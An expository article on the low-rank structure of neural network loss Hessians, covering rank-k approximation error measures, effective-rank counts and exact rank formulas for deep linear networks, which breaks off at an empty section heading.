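# Low-rank structure of neural network loss Hessians: how well a few top eigenvectors reconstruct the curvature

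## The Hessian and how a rank-k approximation is scored

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss with respect to its parameters. It describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Engineers use this curvature to set step sizes in training, decide which weights to prune, and estimate how much a single training example influenced a prediction. The Hessian's size makes it hard to use, because a network with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. For a modest model of ten million parameters, that is a hundred trillion entries.

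The usual way around this is to approximate the matrix using only a few of its eigenvectors, the directions of strongest curvature. This is plausible because most eigenvalues in trained networks are close to zero and a few are large. How good the approximation looks depends on how its quality is measured, and common measures can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same matrix.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

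A neural network is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixels of an image, and returns one or more numbers. Its behaviour depends on a list θ of p adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights. The training set holds N examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ assigns each prediction a penalty for missing its target. The training loss is the average penalty:

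L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

For a network with a single output the simplest choice is squared error, ℓ = ½(f − y)².

The gradient ∇L is the list of the p first derivatives of L, one slope per parameter. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the parameters a little way against it. The Hessian H goes one order further: its entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. For a smooth loss the order of differentiation makes no difference, so H is symmetric. For a small step d in the parameters,

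L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·d + ½ dᵀHd

An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H only rescales, so Hv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Because H is a symmetric p-by-p matrix, it has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another. A step of length t along a unit eigenvector contributes ½λt² to the curvature term, so each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector.

A large positive eigenvalue marks a direction in which the loss curves upwards sharply. If the slope along the eigenvector is zero, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 when λ = 10 and by 0.00005 when λ = 0.01. A zero eigenvalue marks a direction that is flat to second order, though the loss can still change along it through the slope or higher derivatives. Along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downwards. If the gradient is zero there, a small step either way lowers the loss,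 so the point is a saddle rather than a minimum. In practice, training seldom reaches a point where the gradient is exactly zero, and a few small negative eigenvalues usually remain when it ends.

Researchers noticed early that neural network Hessians are nearly singular (a singular matrix has at least one zero eigenvalue). In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed exact Hessians for small networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found them "extremely singular", increasingly so as they added hidden units. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues connected this finding to the 1990s idea of a "flat minimum", a region where the weights can move without changing the loss much.

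Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. On a finite training set, the second derivatives still exist at almost every setting of the weights, and standard software computes them. But they need not approach the second derivatives of the expected loss, the average over all possible data, however many samples one adds. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, gives a one-parameter example, the average of max(0, X − w) over a standard normal variable X. At w = 0, the second derivative for each sample is zero almost surely, so the sample average is zero too, but the second derivative of the true average is about 0.4, all of which comes from the kinks. Measurements on ReLU networks therefore describe the training loss at a point and may not hold for the expected loss.

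### The best matrix of rank k

The eigenvectors and eigenvalues together rebuild the whole matrix:

H = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … + λₚvₚvₚᵀ

Each product vvᵀ is a p-by-p matrix of rank one, meaning that it maps every vector to a multiple of v. The rank of H is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. The rank-k approximation H_k is the sum of the k terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, numbered so that |λ₁| is the largest. With 10,000 parameters and k = 10, storing H_k takes about 100,000 numbers, compared with 100 million for the full matrix.

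Ordering eigenvalues by absolute value matters when H has negative ones. Sorting from most positive to most negative would rank −5 below 0.01, so a rank-k approximation could omit a direction of strong negative curvature.

Judging how close H_k is to H requires a norm, a measure of a matrix's size, and two are common. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which for a symmetric matrix equals the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues. The spectral norm is the greatest length the matrix can give a vector of length one, which for a symmetric matrix equals the largest absolute eigenvalue.

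By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to H than H_k in either norm. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem for the Hessian in its general form, which covers every norm that rotations leave unchanged. The theorem is usually stated in terms of singular values, which for a symmetric matrix like H are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

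To see that no rank-k matrix has a smaller spectral-norm error than H_k, let B be any matrix of rank k. The vectors that B sends to zero form a space of dimension at least p − k, and the first k + 1 eigenvectors of H span a space of dimension k + 1. These dimensions add up to more than p, so the two spaces share a unit vector u. Since Bu = 0, we have (H − B)u = Hu, and since u is a combination of the top k + 1 eigenvectors, Hu has length at least |λₖ₊₁|. The error of B is therefore at least |λₖ₊₁|, which is the error of H_k.

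The theorem identifies the best rank-k approximation but does not guarantee that it is accurate. Its accuracy depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. If all p eigenvalues were equal, an approximation using half of the eigenvectors would still have a relative Frobenius error of 71%.

### One matrix, several scores

As an invented example, a network with 10,000 parameters has a Hessian with ten eigenvalues of 10 and 9,990 of 0.01. Experiments repeatedly find this pattern of a few outliers and a large bulk near zero. How well does H_k approximate the Hessian at k = 10, when it keeps only the ten outliers?

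The relative Frobenius error compares the eigenvalues that the approximation drops with all of them:

‖H − H_k‖ / ‖H‖ = √[(λₖ₊₁² + … + λₚ²) / (λ₁² + … + λₚ²)]

Here the squares of the dropped eigenvalues sum to 9,990 × 0.0001 = 0.999 and the squares of all the eigenvalues sum to 1,000.999, which gives an error of about 3.2%. Some authors report the ratio without the square root, which here is 0.1%, or its complement, the 99.9% of the squared norm that the approximation captures. Figures from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same version.

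The relative spectral-norm error is |λₖ₊₁|/|λ₁|, the magnitude of the first dropped eigenvalue divided by that of the largest. It measures the largest error in H_k's curvature along any direction, relative to the strongest curvature of the Hessian. Here it is 0.01/10, or 0.1%.

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Dividing it by p gives the average curvature over randomly chosen directions. The ten outliers contribute 100 to the trace and the bulk contributes 99.9, so H_k captures about 50% of it. Using H_k to estimate the average effect of adding small random noise to the weights would therefore miss about half of that effect.

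| Eigenvectors kept | Frobenius error | Spectral-norm error | Share of trace captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 32% | 100% | 45% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 55% |
| 5,000 | 2.2% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 9,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 95% |

Going from nine eigenvectors to ten greatly reduces the error in both the Frobenius and spectral norms but barely changes the trace. The next 990 eigenvectors hardly reduce the Frobenius error, and bringing it down to 1% requires keeping 9,000 of the 10,000. The spectral-norm error then stays the same until the last eigenvector is added. Calling a Hessian "well reconstructed" is therefore meaningful only if the measure is specified.

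The measures disagree because one squares the eigenvalues and the trace simply adds them. Squaring turns a thousandfold gap between outliers and bulk into a millionfold gap, so each bulk eigenvalue contributes almost nothing. In the trace, a long tail of tiny eigenvalues can add up to as much as a few large ones. But the trace can mislead when H has negative eigenvalues, because these cancel positive ones. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 10 and −9 has trace 1, so its rank-1 approximation "captures" 1,000% of the trace. Summing absolute values avoids this problem.

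### Counting the eigenvalues that matter

Instead of fixing k and measuring the error, one can count the eigenvalues that are large enough to matter. The exact rank is a poor count because it includes every non-zero eigenvalue, which in the example means all 10,000. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, likewise found many tiny but non-zero eigenvalues in real networks with non-linear units, enough to inflate any count taken at machine precision. They recommend the numerical rank, which is the number of eigenvalues whose absolute value exceeds a small stated threshold. The result can depend heavily on that threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.1 gives a numerical rank of 10, and a threshold of 0.001 gives 10,000.

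Effective ranks use no threshold and count each eigenvalue in proportion to its size. The reason for using them also applies outside neural networks. In *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) examined the connection matrices of 679 real networks, from food webs to nervous systems, and found that the exact rank was often comparable to the full dimension even though the singular values fell off quickly. Slightly changing the entries can make a rank-deficient matrix full rank, but it hardly changes the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares.

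Several formulas are called effective rank. *MLoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, gives both the stable rank and an entropy-based version. The entropy version divides each absolute eigenvalue by the sum of all the absolute eigenvalues, treats the resulting shares as probabilities, and takes the exponential of their entropy. The participation ratio is one over the sum of the squares of these shares. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that it never exceeds the entropy version. Both equal K when K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The example looks close to this case, but the formulas give widely different counts.

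| Count | How to compute it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | sum of squares ÷ largest square | 10 |
| Nuclear rank | sum of absolute values ÷ largest absolute value | 20 |
| Participation ratio | square of the sum of absolute values ÷ sum of squares | 40 |
| Entropy effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the shares | 631 |
| Exact rank | number of non-zero eigenvalues | 10,000 |

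Thibeault and colleagues note that the stable, nuclear, entropy and exact ranks always come in this order, from smallest to largest. The same name can refer to different measures. *MLoRA* also uses a participation ratio, but computes it from squared singular values, which gives 10 in the example instead of the table's 40.

Even in this simple case, three numbers that people often confuse can differ. There are 10 outliers. The numerical rank is 10 or 10,000, depending on the threshold. The required rank could be 10 for a use that needs the worst-case curvature to within 0.1%, and 9,000 for one that needs a 1% Frobenius error.

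Real spectra are less tidy, so the number of outliers is also uncertain. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) reports a trained network with 7,861 parameters and a largest eigenvalue of 95.6. There is no sharp break between the outliers and the bulk, so the paper estimates "about ten" outliers from a plot of the leading 30 eigenvalues and offers the participation ratio as a heuristic alternative to visual inspection. The matrix was an approximate Hessian built only from first derivatives, which is one of the two terms in a standard decomposition of the Hessian.

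### Splitting the Hessian in two

The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs, so the chain rule applies. Take a single example and a network with a single output f. Differentiating ℓ(f(θ)) once gives

∇ℓ = ℓ′(f) ∇f

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Differentiating again, with the product rule, gives two terms:

∇²ℓ = ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f

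The first term contains only first derivatives of the network, while the second contains its second derivatives ∇²f, weighted by the slope of the loss at the current prediction. Averaging these terms over the N examples gives the Gauss-Newton term H_o and the functional term H_f, so H = H_o + H_f.

A network with two parameters illustrates both H_o and H_f. Suppose f = ab, with one training example, target y and loss ½(f − y)². At a = b = 1, the residual is r = 1 − y. The gradient of f is (1, 1), so every entry of H_o is 1. The only nonzero second derivative of f is ∂²f/∂a∂b = 1, so H_f has r in its two off-diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of the sum are 2 + r, along the direction in which a and b grow together, and −r, along the direction in which one grows as the other shrinks. If the target is 0, the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the loss curves downward along the second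 direction. If the target is 1, the fit is perfect, H_f vanishes, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The second eigenvalue is 0 because the loss stays constant when one parameter grows and the other shrinks so that their product remains 1.

With K outputs f₁, …, f_K the same steps apply with more indices. The gradient for one example is the sum over outputs c of (∂ℓ/∂f_c)∇f_c. Differentiating the factors ∂ℓ/∂f_c brings in the K-by-K matrix A of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and differentiating the factors ∇f_c brings in each output's curvature. Let J be the Jacobian, the K-by-p matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. Then

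H_o = average over examples of JᵀAJ

H_f = average over examples of Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂f_c) ∇²f_c

Singh and colleagues named H_o the outer-product Hessian and H_f the functional Hessian. The loss ℓ is convex in the network's outputs if it is squared error or cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For cross-entropy, the outputs here are the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities. With either loss, A has no negative eigenvalues and neither does H_o, so all negative curvature in H must come from H_f.

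### How many directions the data can fill

The formula for H_o gives a limit on its rank almost for free. The matrix J has K rows, so JᵀAJ has rank at most K for each example. Ranks add at most, so with N examples

rank(H_o) ≤ NK

and at least p − NK eigenvalues of H_o are exactly zero whenever p exceeds NK. A network with a million parameters and 1,000 examples in ten classes has at least 990,000 of them. Sagun and colleagues gave the one-output form of this argument, with at least p − N zero eigenvalues, as a possible explanation of the singular Hessians they had measured.

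The conclusion about H_o carries over to H only if H_f is small. Each example's contribution to H_f contains the factor ∂ℓ/∂f_c, which for squared error is the residual. If the network fits every example exactly, these factors are all zero, and so is H_f. A zero gradient is not enough, because the gradients of different examples can cancel without any of them being zero. Sagun and colleagues therefore also assumed that near a minimum the factors are uncorrelated with the network's curvature, so that the contributions to H_f roughly cancel too. In linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, a weaker condition is enough. Singh and colleagues show that under squared error, H_f in these networks depends on the data only through the average product of residual and input, so it is zero once the residuals are uncorrelated with the inputs, even if the residuals themselves are not zero.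 Squared error also makes H_f and H_o easier to compare because A is constant. Under cross-entropy, A also shrinks as the predictions become confident and correct, so H_f can shrink without becoming small relative to H_o.

Part of the evidence that H_f shrinks comes from the Hessian's negative eigenvalues. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*, trained a network of 6,220 parameters on 500 digit images and plotted the sum of these eigenvalues against the training loss. The points lay almost on a straight line through zero. The paper treats the probability of the correct class as the network's output, which changes the split between H_o and H_f somewhat, but H_o has no negative eigenvalues under either definition. A negative eigenvalue of H therefore proves that H_f has one at least as negative. Small negative eigenvalues of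 H are weaker evidence that H_f is small, because H_o may offset negative curvature in H_f and because H_f may have large positive eigenvalues. Both Wei and Schwab (2019) and Sagun and colleagues rely on H_f not having positive eigenvalues much larger in magnitude than its negative ones.

Small networks fitted almost perfectly to a few hundred images are also the case in which H_f is most likely to be negligible. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight language model with 120 billion parameters on a body of Wikipedia text and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They read these as directions in which the loss could still fall steeply, a sign that the model had not memorised the text. They call the plot only indicative, because they do not know the model's training regimen or data and lacked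 the resources to repeat the test with datasets of different sizes. Still, the result is good reason not to assume that H_f is negligible for a large language model on text it does not fit closely.

The bound also doesn't always limit the rank. One network in the 2016 experiments had ten hidden units and 7,960 parameters, and it trained on 1,000 images in ten classes. NK is then 10,000, more than the number of parameters, so the bound permits an H_o of full rank. Singh and colleagues found bounds based on sample count too coarse to be of much use, and in one of their tests the bound exceeded the number of parameters. Arjevani adds that the large bulk of eigenvalues near zero persists when the samples far outnumber the parameters, and also in the expected loss, which involves no finite sample. A shortage of data can force eigenvalues to zero, but most of the flatness must have another source,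 and the network's architecture is the obvious candidate.

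## How layer widths limit the rank: exact formulas for linear networks

The effect of architecture is easiest to work out in a deep linear network. Such a network computes a linear function of its input however many layers it has, so it has little practical use. But its loss is still a complicated function of the weights, because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Singh and colleagues found formulas for the rank of its Hessian that depend on little more than the layer widths. The rank grows with the sum of the widths, while the number of parameters grows with the products of neighbouring widths. A wide network therefore has many more parameters than the rank of its Hessian, and the difference is the number of zero eigenvalues.

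### One block for each pair of layers

A linear network with L weight matrices (L no longer denotes the loss) computes

F(x) = W_L W_{L−1} … W₁ x

The input has d coordinates, the output has K, and the hidden layers have widths M₁ to M_{L−1}. With squared error, the training data affect a linear network's Hessian only through two matrices, which makes the problem tractable. The first, Σ, is the average of xxᵀ over the examples, and its rank r is the number of independent directions the inputs span. The second, Ω, is the average of the residual times the input, (F(x) − y)xᵀ, and its rank is s. In a ReLU network, different inputs activate different units, so the Hessian depends on more than these two matrices.

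To differentiate with respect to layer k, split the product there. Let U_k be the product of all the weight matrices above layer k and D_k the product of all those below it, so that F(x) = U_k W_k D_k x. The gradient of the loss with respect to W_k is then

U_kᵀ Ω D_kᵀ

The Hessian has one block for each pair of layers k and l, containing the derivatives of layer k's gradient with respect to W_l. This gradient depends on W_l through Ω, because the residual depends on the product of all the weights, and this dependence gives the block of H_o. If l differs from k, W_l is also a factor of U_k or D_k, which gives the block of H_f. Neither U_k nor D_k contains W_k, so the diagonal blocks of H_f are zero. The eigenvalues of H_f therefore sum to zero, so H_f has both positive and negative eigenvalues unless it is zero.

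### Every change passes through one small matrix

Suppose each weight matrix W_l changes by a small amount ΔW_l. To first order, the product of all the weight matrices changes by

Δ = U₁ ΔW₁ D₁ + U₂ ΔW₂ D₂ + … + U_L ΔW_L D_L

which is a K-by-d matrix. When H_o multiplies the parameter change, the part of the result that belongs to layer k is

U_kᵀ Δ Σ D_kᵀ

The individual changes affect this expression only through Δ, which is the same for every layer. Take a network with 64 input coordinates, hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons, ten outputs and no bias terms. It has 64×30 + 30×20 + 20×10 = 2,720 parameters. H_o maps any change in these parameters to a 10-by-64 matrix and computes its output from that matrix's 640 entries, so its rank is at most 640. If the inputs span only r of the d directions, multiplying by Σ removes the rest, and the limit is Kr.

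A narrow hidden layer lowers the rank further, because every product of weights must pass through it. Let q be the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. To count the dimensions that survive, Singh and colleagues use a lemma about Kronecker products. The Kronecker product P ⊗ Q is the matrix that carries out the two-sided multiplication X → PXQᵀ when the entries of X are in a single list. Let I_a be the identity matrix of size a. The lemma gives the rank of the matrix that stacks I_a ⊗ C on top of E ⊗ I_b, where C has b columns and E has a columns:

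rank = a·rank(C) + b·rank(E) − rank(C)·rank(E)

The lemma follows from the dimension of the stacked matrix's null space. This matrix maps an a-by-b matrix X to the pair XCᵀ and EX. Both are zero exactly when every row of X lies in the null space of C and every column lies in the null space of E. Such matrices X form a space of dimension (a − rank(E))(b − rank(C)), and subtracting this from ab gives the rank.

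H_o has this structure in disguise. Its last step expands a K-by-r matrix X into one block U_kᵀXD_kᵀ for each layer. Suppose the narrowest layer is a hidden one, and let U be the product of the weight matrices above it and D the product of those below. The blocks for the lower layers all contain the factor UᵀX, and those for the upper layers all contain XDᵀ. If every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, all the blocks vanish exactly when UᵀX and XDᵀ are both zero. The lemma then applies with a = K, b = r and both ranks equal to q:

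rank(H_o) = Kq + rq − q² = q(r + K − q)

The same formula holds when r or K is the smallest dimension. In the example q is 10, so the rank is 10 × 64 = 640, the most that the compression allows. Narrowing the second hidden layer from 20 neurons to five would reduce the rank to 345. The assumption about the weight matrices holds with probability one for the usual random initialisations.

A geometric argument leads to the same number. The product of the weight matrices can be any K-by-d matrix of rank at most q, the narrowest width. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) uses the fact that these matrices form a set of dimension q(K + d − q). It proves that if the product has rank exactly q, small changes to the weights can move it in every direction within that set. The rank of H_o is therefore the number of independent ways in which a small weight change can alter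 the network's outputs on the training inputs. In the remaining directions, changes to different layers cancel out, as when a grows and b shrinks in the network f = ab.

### Why the functional term depends on the widths

In the part of H_f's output that belongs to layer k, changes to the layers below k and changes to the layers above k enter through separate matrices, not a single shared one. The sizes of these matrices depend on the widths next to layer k, so H_f has a higher rank when the network has more neurons.

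Singh and colleagues apply the Kronecker lemma to the columns of H_f for one layer at a time and add up the ranks. With M the total number of hidden neurons, this gives

rank(H_f) ≤ 2qM + 2qs − Lq²

where s replaces q if it is smaller. At initialisation, they found that s equals the smaller of r and K, so q stays in place. In the example, s is 10, and the three layers contribute 300, 400 and 200, for a total of 900.

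The result is an upper bound because columns from different layers could overlap. They do not overlap in a network with one hidden layer, so the bound is exact. In that case, the non-zero eigenvalues of H_f are plus and minus the non-zero singular values of Ω, each repeated M₁ times. Singh and colleagues also found the bound to be exact at initialisation in deeper networks, but they did not prove it.

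Together, the ranks of H_o and H_f limit the rank of the full Hessian in the example to 640 + 900 = 1,540. The ranks that Singh and colleagues measured follow a slightly smaller formula, which gives 1,440:

rank(H) = 2qM − Lq² + q(r + K)

The upper bound exceeds this formula by 2qs − q², which is 100 here.

| Matrix | Rank | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H_o | q(r + K − q) | proof |
| H_f | at most 2qM + 2qs − Lq² | proof |
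| H | 2qM − Lq² + q(r + K) | held in every experiment |

The network f = ab is a small test of these formulas. With L = 2 and every width equal to 1, they give ranks of 1 for H_o, 2 for H_f and 2 for H, all of which match the matrices found earlier when the residual is not zero. However, the formula for H does not hold at every setting of full-rank weights. At a = b = 1 with a target of 3, H_o and H_f cancel in one direction, so H has eigenvalues 0 and 2 and its rank is only 1. In this network the formula fails only when ab equals the target or a third of it, and a random initialisation almost surely avoids both.

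### Counting the flat directions

The number of zero eigenvalues, or rank deficiency, is easier to interpret than the rank itself. If the inputs span all d directions, subtracting the formula for rank(H) from the number of parameters leaves

(d − q)(M₁ − q) + (M₁ − q)(M₂ − q) + … + (M_{L−1} − q)(K − q)

This is the number of parameters in a network with every width, including those of the input and output, reduced by q. In the example, the smaller network has widths 54, 20, 10 and 0, so it has 54×20 + 20×10 + 10×0 = 1,280 parameters. Subtracting 1,280 from 2,720 gives 1,440 again.

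The rank can also be written as a sum over layers. A weight matrix between layers of widths m and n has mn parameters and contributes mn − (m − q)(n − q) = q(m + n − q) to the rank. Trager and colleagues use the same expression for the dimension of the set of m-by-n matrices of rank at most q. So the Hessian has as many non-zero eigenvalues as the network would have degrees of freedom if every weight matrix had rank q. In the example, the three layers contribute 840, 400 and 200.

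Bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output, have little effect on these results. Singh and colleagues prove that, for inputs with zero mean, biases raise the rank of H_o by at most K. For the full Hessian of a network without a bottleneck, they found a formula that fits their experiments. In the example, the biases add 60 parameters and, by this formula, raise the rank by 30, so the share of non-zero eigenvalues stays at 53%.

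### How the fraction changes with width and depth

Doubling the hidden widths in the example more than doubles the number of parameters but adds only 1,000 to the rank, because each additional hidden neuron adds 2q = 20. The rank of H_o does not change.

| Hidden widths | Parameters | rank(H_o) | rank(H) | rank(H) ÷ parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20 | 2,720 | 640 | 1,440 | 53% |
| 60, 40 | 6,640 | 640 | 2,440 | 37% |
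| 120, 80 | 18,080 | 640 | 4,440 | 25% |

With two or more hidden layers, the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, but the rank grows only in proportion to the width, so the ratio of rank to parameters tends to zero. With one hidden layer, both grow in proportion to the width, and the ratio tends to 2q/(r + K), which is 27% for 64 inputs and ten outputs.

For networks with two hidden layers of equal width, the formula from Singh and colleagues implies that the fraction falls toward zero as width grows. With 64 inputs and ten outputs, it is 26% at a width of 100, 3.8% at 1,000 and 0.4% at 10,000. Singh and colleagues describe the fraction as saturating at a small level, which fits the appearance of their plot. The curve flattens as it falls, so it can seem to level off over a limited range of widths.

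Adding depth does lead to a positive limit. Each additional layer of constant width M₁ adds M₁² parameters and (M₁ − q)² zero eigenvalues, so the fraction tends to

1 − (1 − q/M₁)²

For q = 10 this is 56% at a width of 30 and 2% at a width of 1,000. Adding depth can raise the fraction, although Singh and colleagues list depth among the factors that lower it. With 64 inputs, ten outputs and layers of width 30, the fraction rises from 51% with one hidden layer towards 56% as more are added.

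In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at many positions in an image, the Hessian's rank also grows more slowly than the number of parameters. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Singh, Hofmann and Schölkopf, 2023) found that the rank grows linearly with the number of channels, the counterpart of width, while the number of parameters grows quadratically. Its upper bounds on the rank for linear convolutional networks are exact with one hidden layer. A fully connected network is the special case in which each filter covers the whole input.

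A rank that is a small fraction of the parameter count can still mean a large number of eigenvectors. A linear network with 784 independent inputs, two hidden layers of 3,000 neurons and ten outputs has about 11.4 million parameters and a predicted rank of 127,640, or 1.1% of the parameter count. Storing that many eigenvectors would take about 1.5 trillion numbers. The formula explains why most directions are flat, but it predicts a rank far larger than the number of outliers found in experiments, which is only a handful.

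### What training changes

These figures for the full Hessian apply to a network at initialisation. At a perfect fit, H_f vanishes and the ranks in the table would all be 640, which is 24%, 10% and 3.5% of the parameters, respectively.

Singh and colleagues observed this drop in rank in a linear network with hidden layers of 25, 20 and 15 neurons, trained on targets from a linear map that the network could fit exactly. The rank began to drop only when the training error reached about 10⁻³⁰, where the residuals are about 10⁻¹⁵, close to the precision limit of 64-bit arithmetic. The eigenvalues from H_f were too small to matter for most purposes long before then.

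Training could also reduce the rank of the weight matrices, which would lower the rank of the Hessian but leave the upper bounds valid. Singh and colleagues prove that square weight matrices do not lose rank in finite time, under assumptions about the data and the initial weights and with gradient descent idealised as a continuous process. In their experiments, weight matrices of other shapes did not lose rank either.

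The non-zero eigenvalues at the end of training can differ in size for reasons unrelated to the data. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyse linear networks trained on balanced data, in which no input direction is stronger than another. Let ρ be the rank of the target map and d* the smaller of the input and output dimensions. Under their assumptions about the initial weights, the Hessian ends up with ρ² larger eigenvalues and ρ(d* + K − 2ρ) smaller ones. Their total number, ρ(d* + K − ρ), has the same form as the formula for rank(H_o). For a target map of rank five with ten inputs and ten outputs, there are 25 larger eigenvalues and 50 smaller ones.

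The ratio between the two groups is about L, the number of layers, and exactly L in the limit when the initial weights have equal singular values. In simulations with two to seven layers, the measured ratio was close to L. Depth alone can therefore split the spectrum, but a ratio of seven is much smaller than the thousandfold gap in the invented example at the start.

### Rank as a number of effective parameters

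Singh and colleagues interpret the rank as the effective number of parameters. If the matrix of a quadratic loss has rank 1,440, one can rotate the coordinates so that the loss depends on only 1,440 of them. Singh and colleagues connect this to an older measure by Gull and MacKay, which sums λ/(λ + ε) over the eigenvalues. The constant ε sets the strength of the prior, the assumption about the weights before any data. Eigenvalues much larger than ε each add almost one to the sum, and those much smaller add almost nothing, so at a minimum of the loss the sum approaches the rank as ε goes to zero.

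How small ε must be depends on the spectrum. The invented example at the start has rank 10,000, but setting ε to 1 gives an effective count of 108.

The rank can also understate complexity, because it depends only on second derivatives. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, compare it with the local learning coefficient. This coefficient describes how fast the volume of nearby parameter settings with almost minimal loss shrinks as the tolerance for excess loss decreases. In a model without redundant parameters, it is half the number of parameters. Muta and Imaizumi prove that at a local minimum of the expected loss, the rank of the Hessian is at most twice the coefficient, provided the loss is analytic, which excludes the kinks of ReLU.

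The Hessian's rank can differ from twice the learning coefficient, as the network f = ab shows. If the target is 0, the loss is ½a²b². The point a = b = 0 is a minimum where every second derivative is zero, so the rank is 0. But the loss rises when both parameters move away from zero, and twice the learning coefficient is 1. A low rank at a minimum therefore does not guarantee an equally simple model.

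### Testing the formulas

Small eigenvalues make the exact rank hard to measure, since rounding errors can hide them or create false ones. Singh and colleagues therefore computed full Hessians in 64-bit precision and found all their singular values. They rejected iterative methods, which need less memory but work well only when the spectrum has clear gaps. To make the exact calculation feasible, they reduced the images to 64 pixels, and to 16 for the deepest networks.

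The tests used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with different loss functions, initialisations, and network widths and depths. The predicted ranks matched the measured ranks exactly, though the formula needed a small change for cross-entropy.

One test varied the number of examples for a network with hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 neurons. The sample size affected the rank only through r, the number of independent directions the inputs span. According to the formula, once r reaches 10, each new independent input adds 10 to the rank until r reaches 64, after which more examples add nothing. For 300 examples and ten outputs, the bound based on sample count allows H_o a rank of up to 3,000, while the width formula gives 640.

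These experiments are strong evidence for the formula in small linear networks, but calculating the rank exactly is infeasible for large ones. *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank* (Bar, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate the rank near a minimum without computing the Hessian. The method runs gradient descent with added noise and records the average rise in the loss. With suitably scaled noise, every curved direction eventually adds the same amount to this average, because the weights stay closer to the minimum along steeper directions. Flat directions add nothing, so dividing the average rise by the contribution of one curved direction gives the rank.

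Bar and colleagues report accurate rank estimates for linear and non-linear networks, but the process must run for much longer than one divided by the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. If a non-linear network has many tiny eigenvalues, a run of practical length will miss some of them and measure something closer to a numerical rank.

### What one can prove for ReLU networks

For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Singh and colleagues prove a weaker result:

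rank(H_o) ≤ M̃(r + K − 1)

Here M̃ is the number of hidden neurons that are active for at least some inputs. The proof treats the network as a sum of M̃ networks with one hidden neuron each. If the inputs span r directions, each of these networks has r incoming weights and K outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves its output unchanged, so at most r + K − 1 weight directions can affect the output. The proof also assumes that the inputs that activate each neuron span all r directions, which is usually true once the number of examples exceeds 2d. At a minimum where H_f vanishes, the same bound applies to the full Hessian.

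The bound is loose. A network with 64 inputs, 30 hidden neurons and ten outputs has 2,220 parameters, and the bound is 2,190, which guarantees only 30 flat directions, one for each hidden neuron. For a linear network of the same shape, the formula gives H_o a rank of 640, which leaves 1,580 flat directions.

For ReLU networks, no exact formula can depend on widths alone, because the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the network's function varies with the weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) prove in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* that this number is below the parameter count at any depth beyond a single layer, because hidden neurons can be rescaled without changing the function. Their first example is a network with one input, two hidden neurons, one output and seven parameters, including biases. The number is five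 at one setting of the weights but only two at another, where the ReLU at the output hides the first neuron's contribution.

In non-linear networks, the linear formula therefore gives only an estimate of the numerical rank. Its accuracy depends on how much of the Hessian remains in the small eigenvalues beyond the predicted rank.

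## How the reconstruction error falls in non-linear networks

To test the rank formula for linear networks on non-linear ones, Singh and colleagues kept as many eigenvectors as the formula predicts and measured the error in the reconstructed Hessian. In a small ReLU network the error was only 0.002%, but the approximation kept about half of all the eigenvectors. This result doesn't show how much of the Hessian the first ten or hundred capture, which depends on how quickly the eigenvalues decrease from the largest down.

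### The reconstruction experiments

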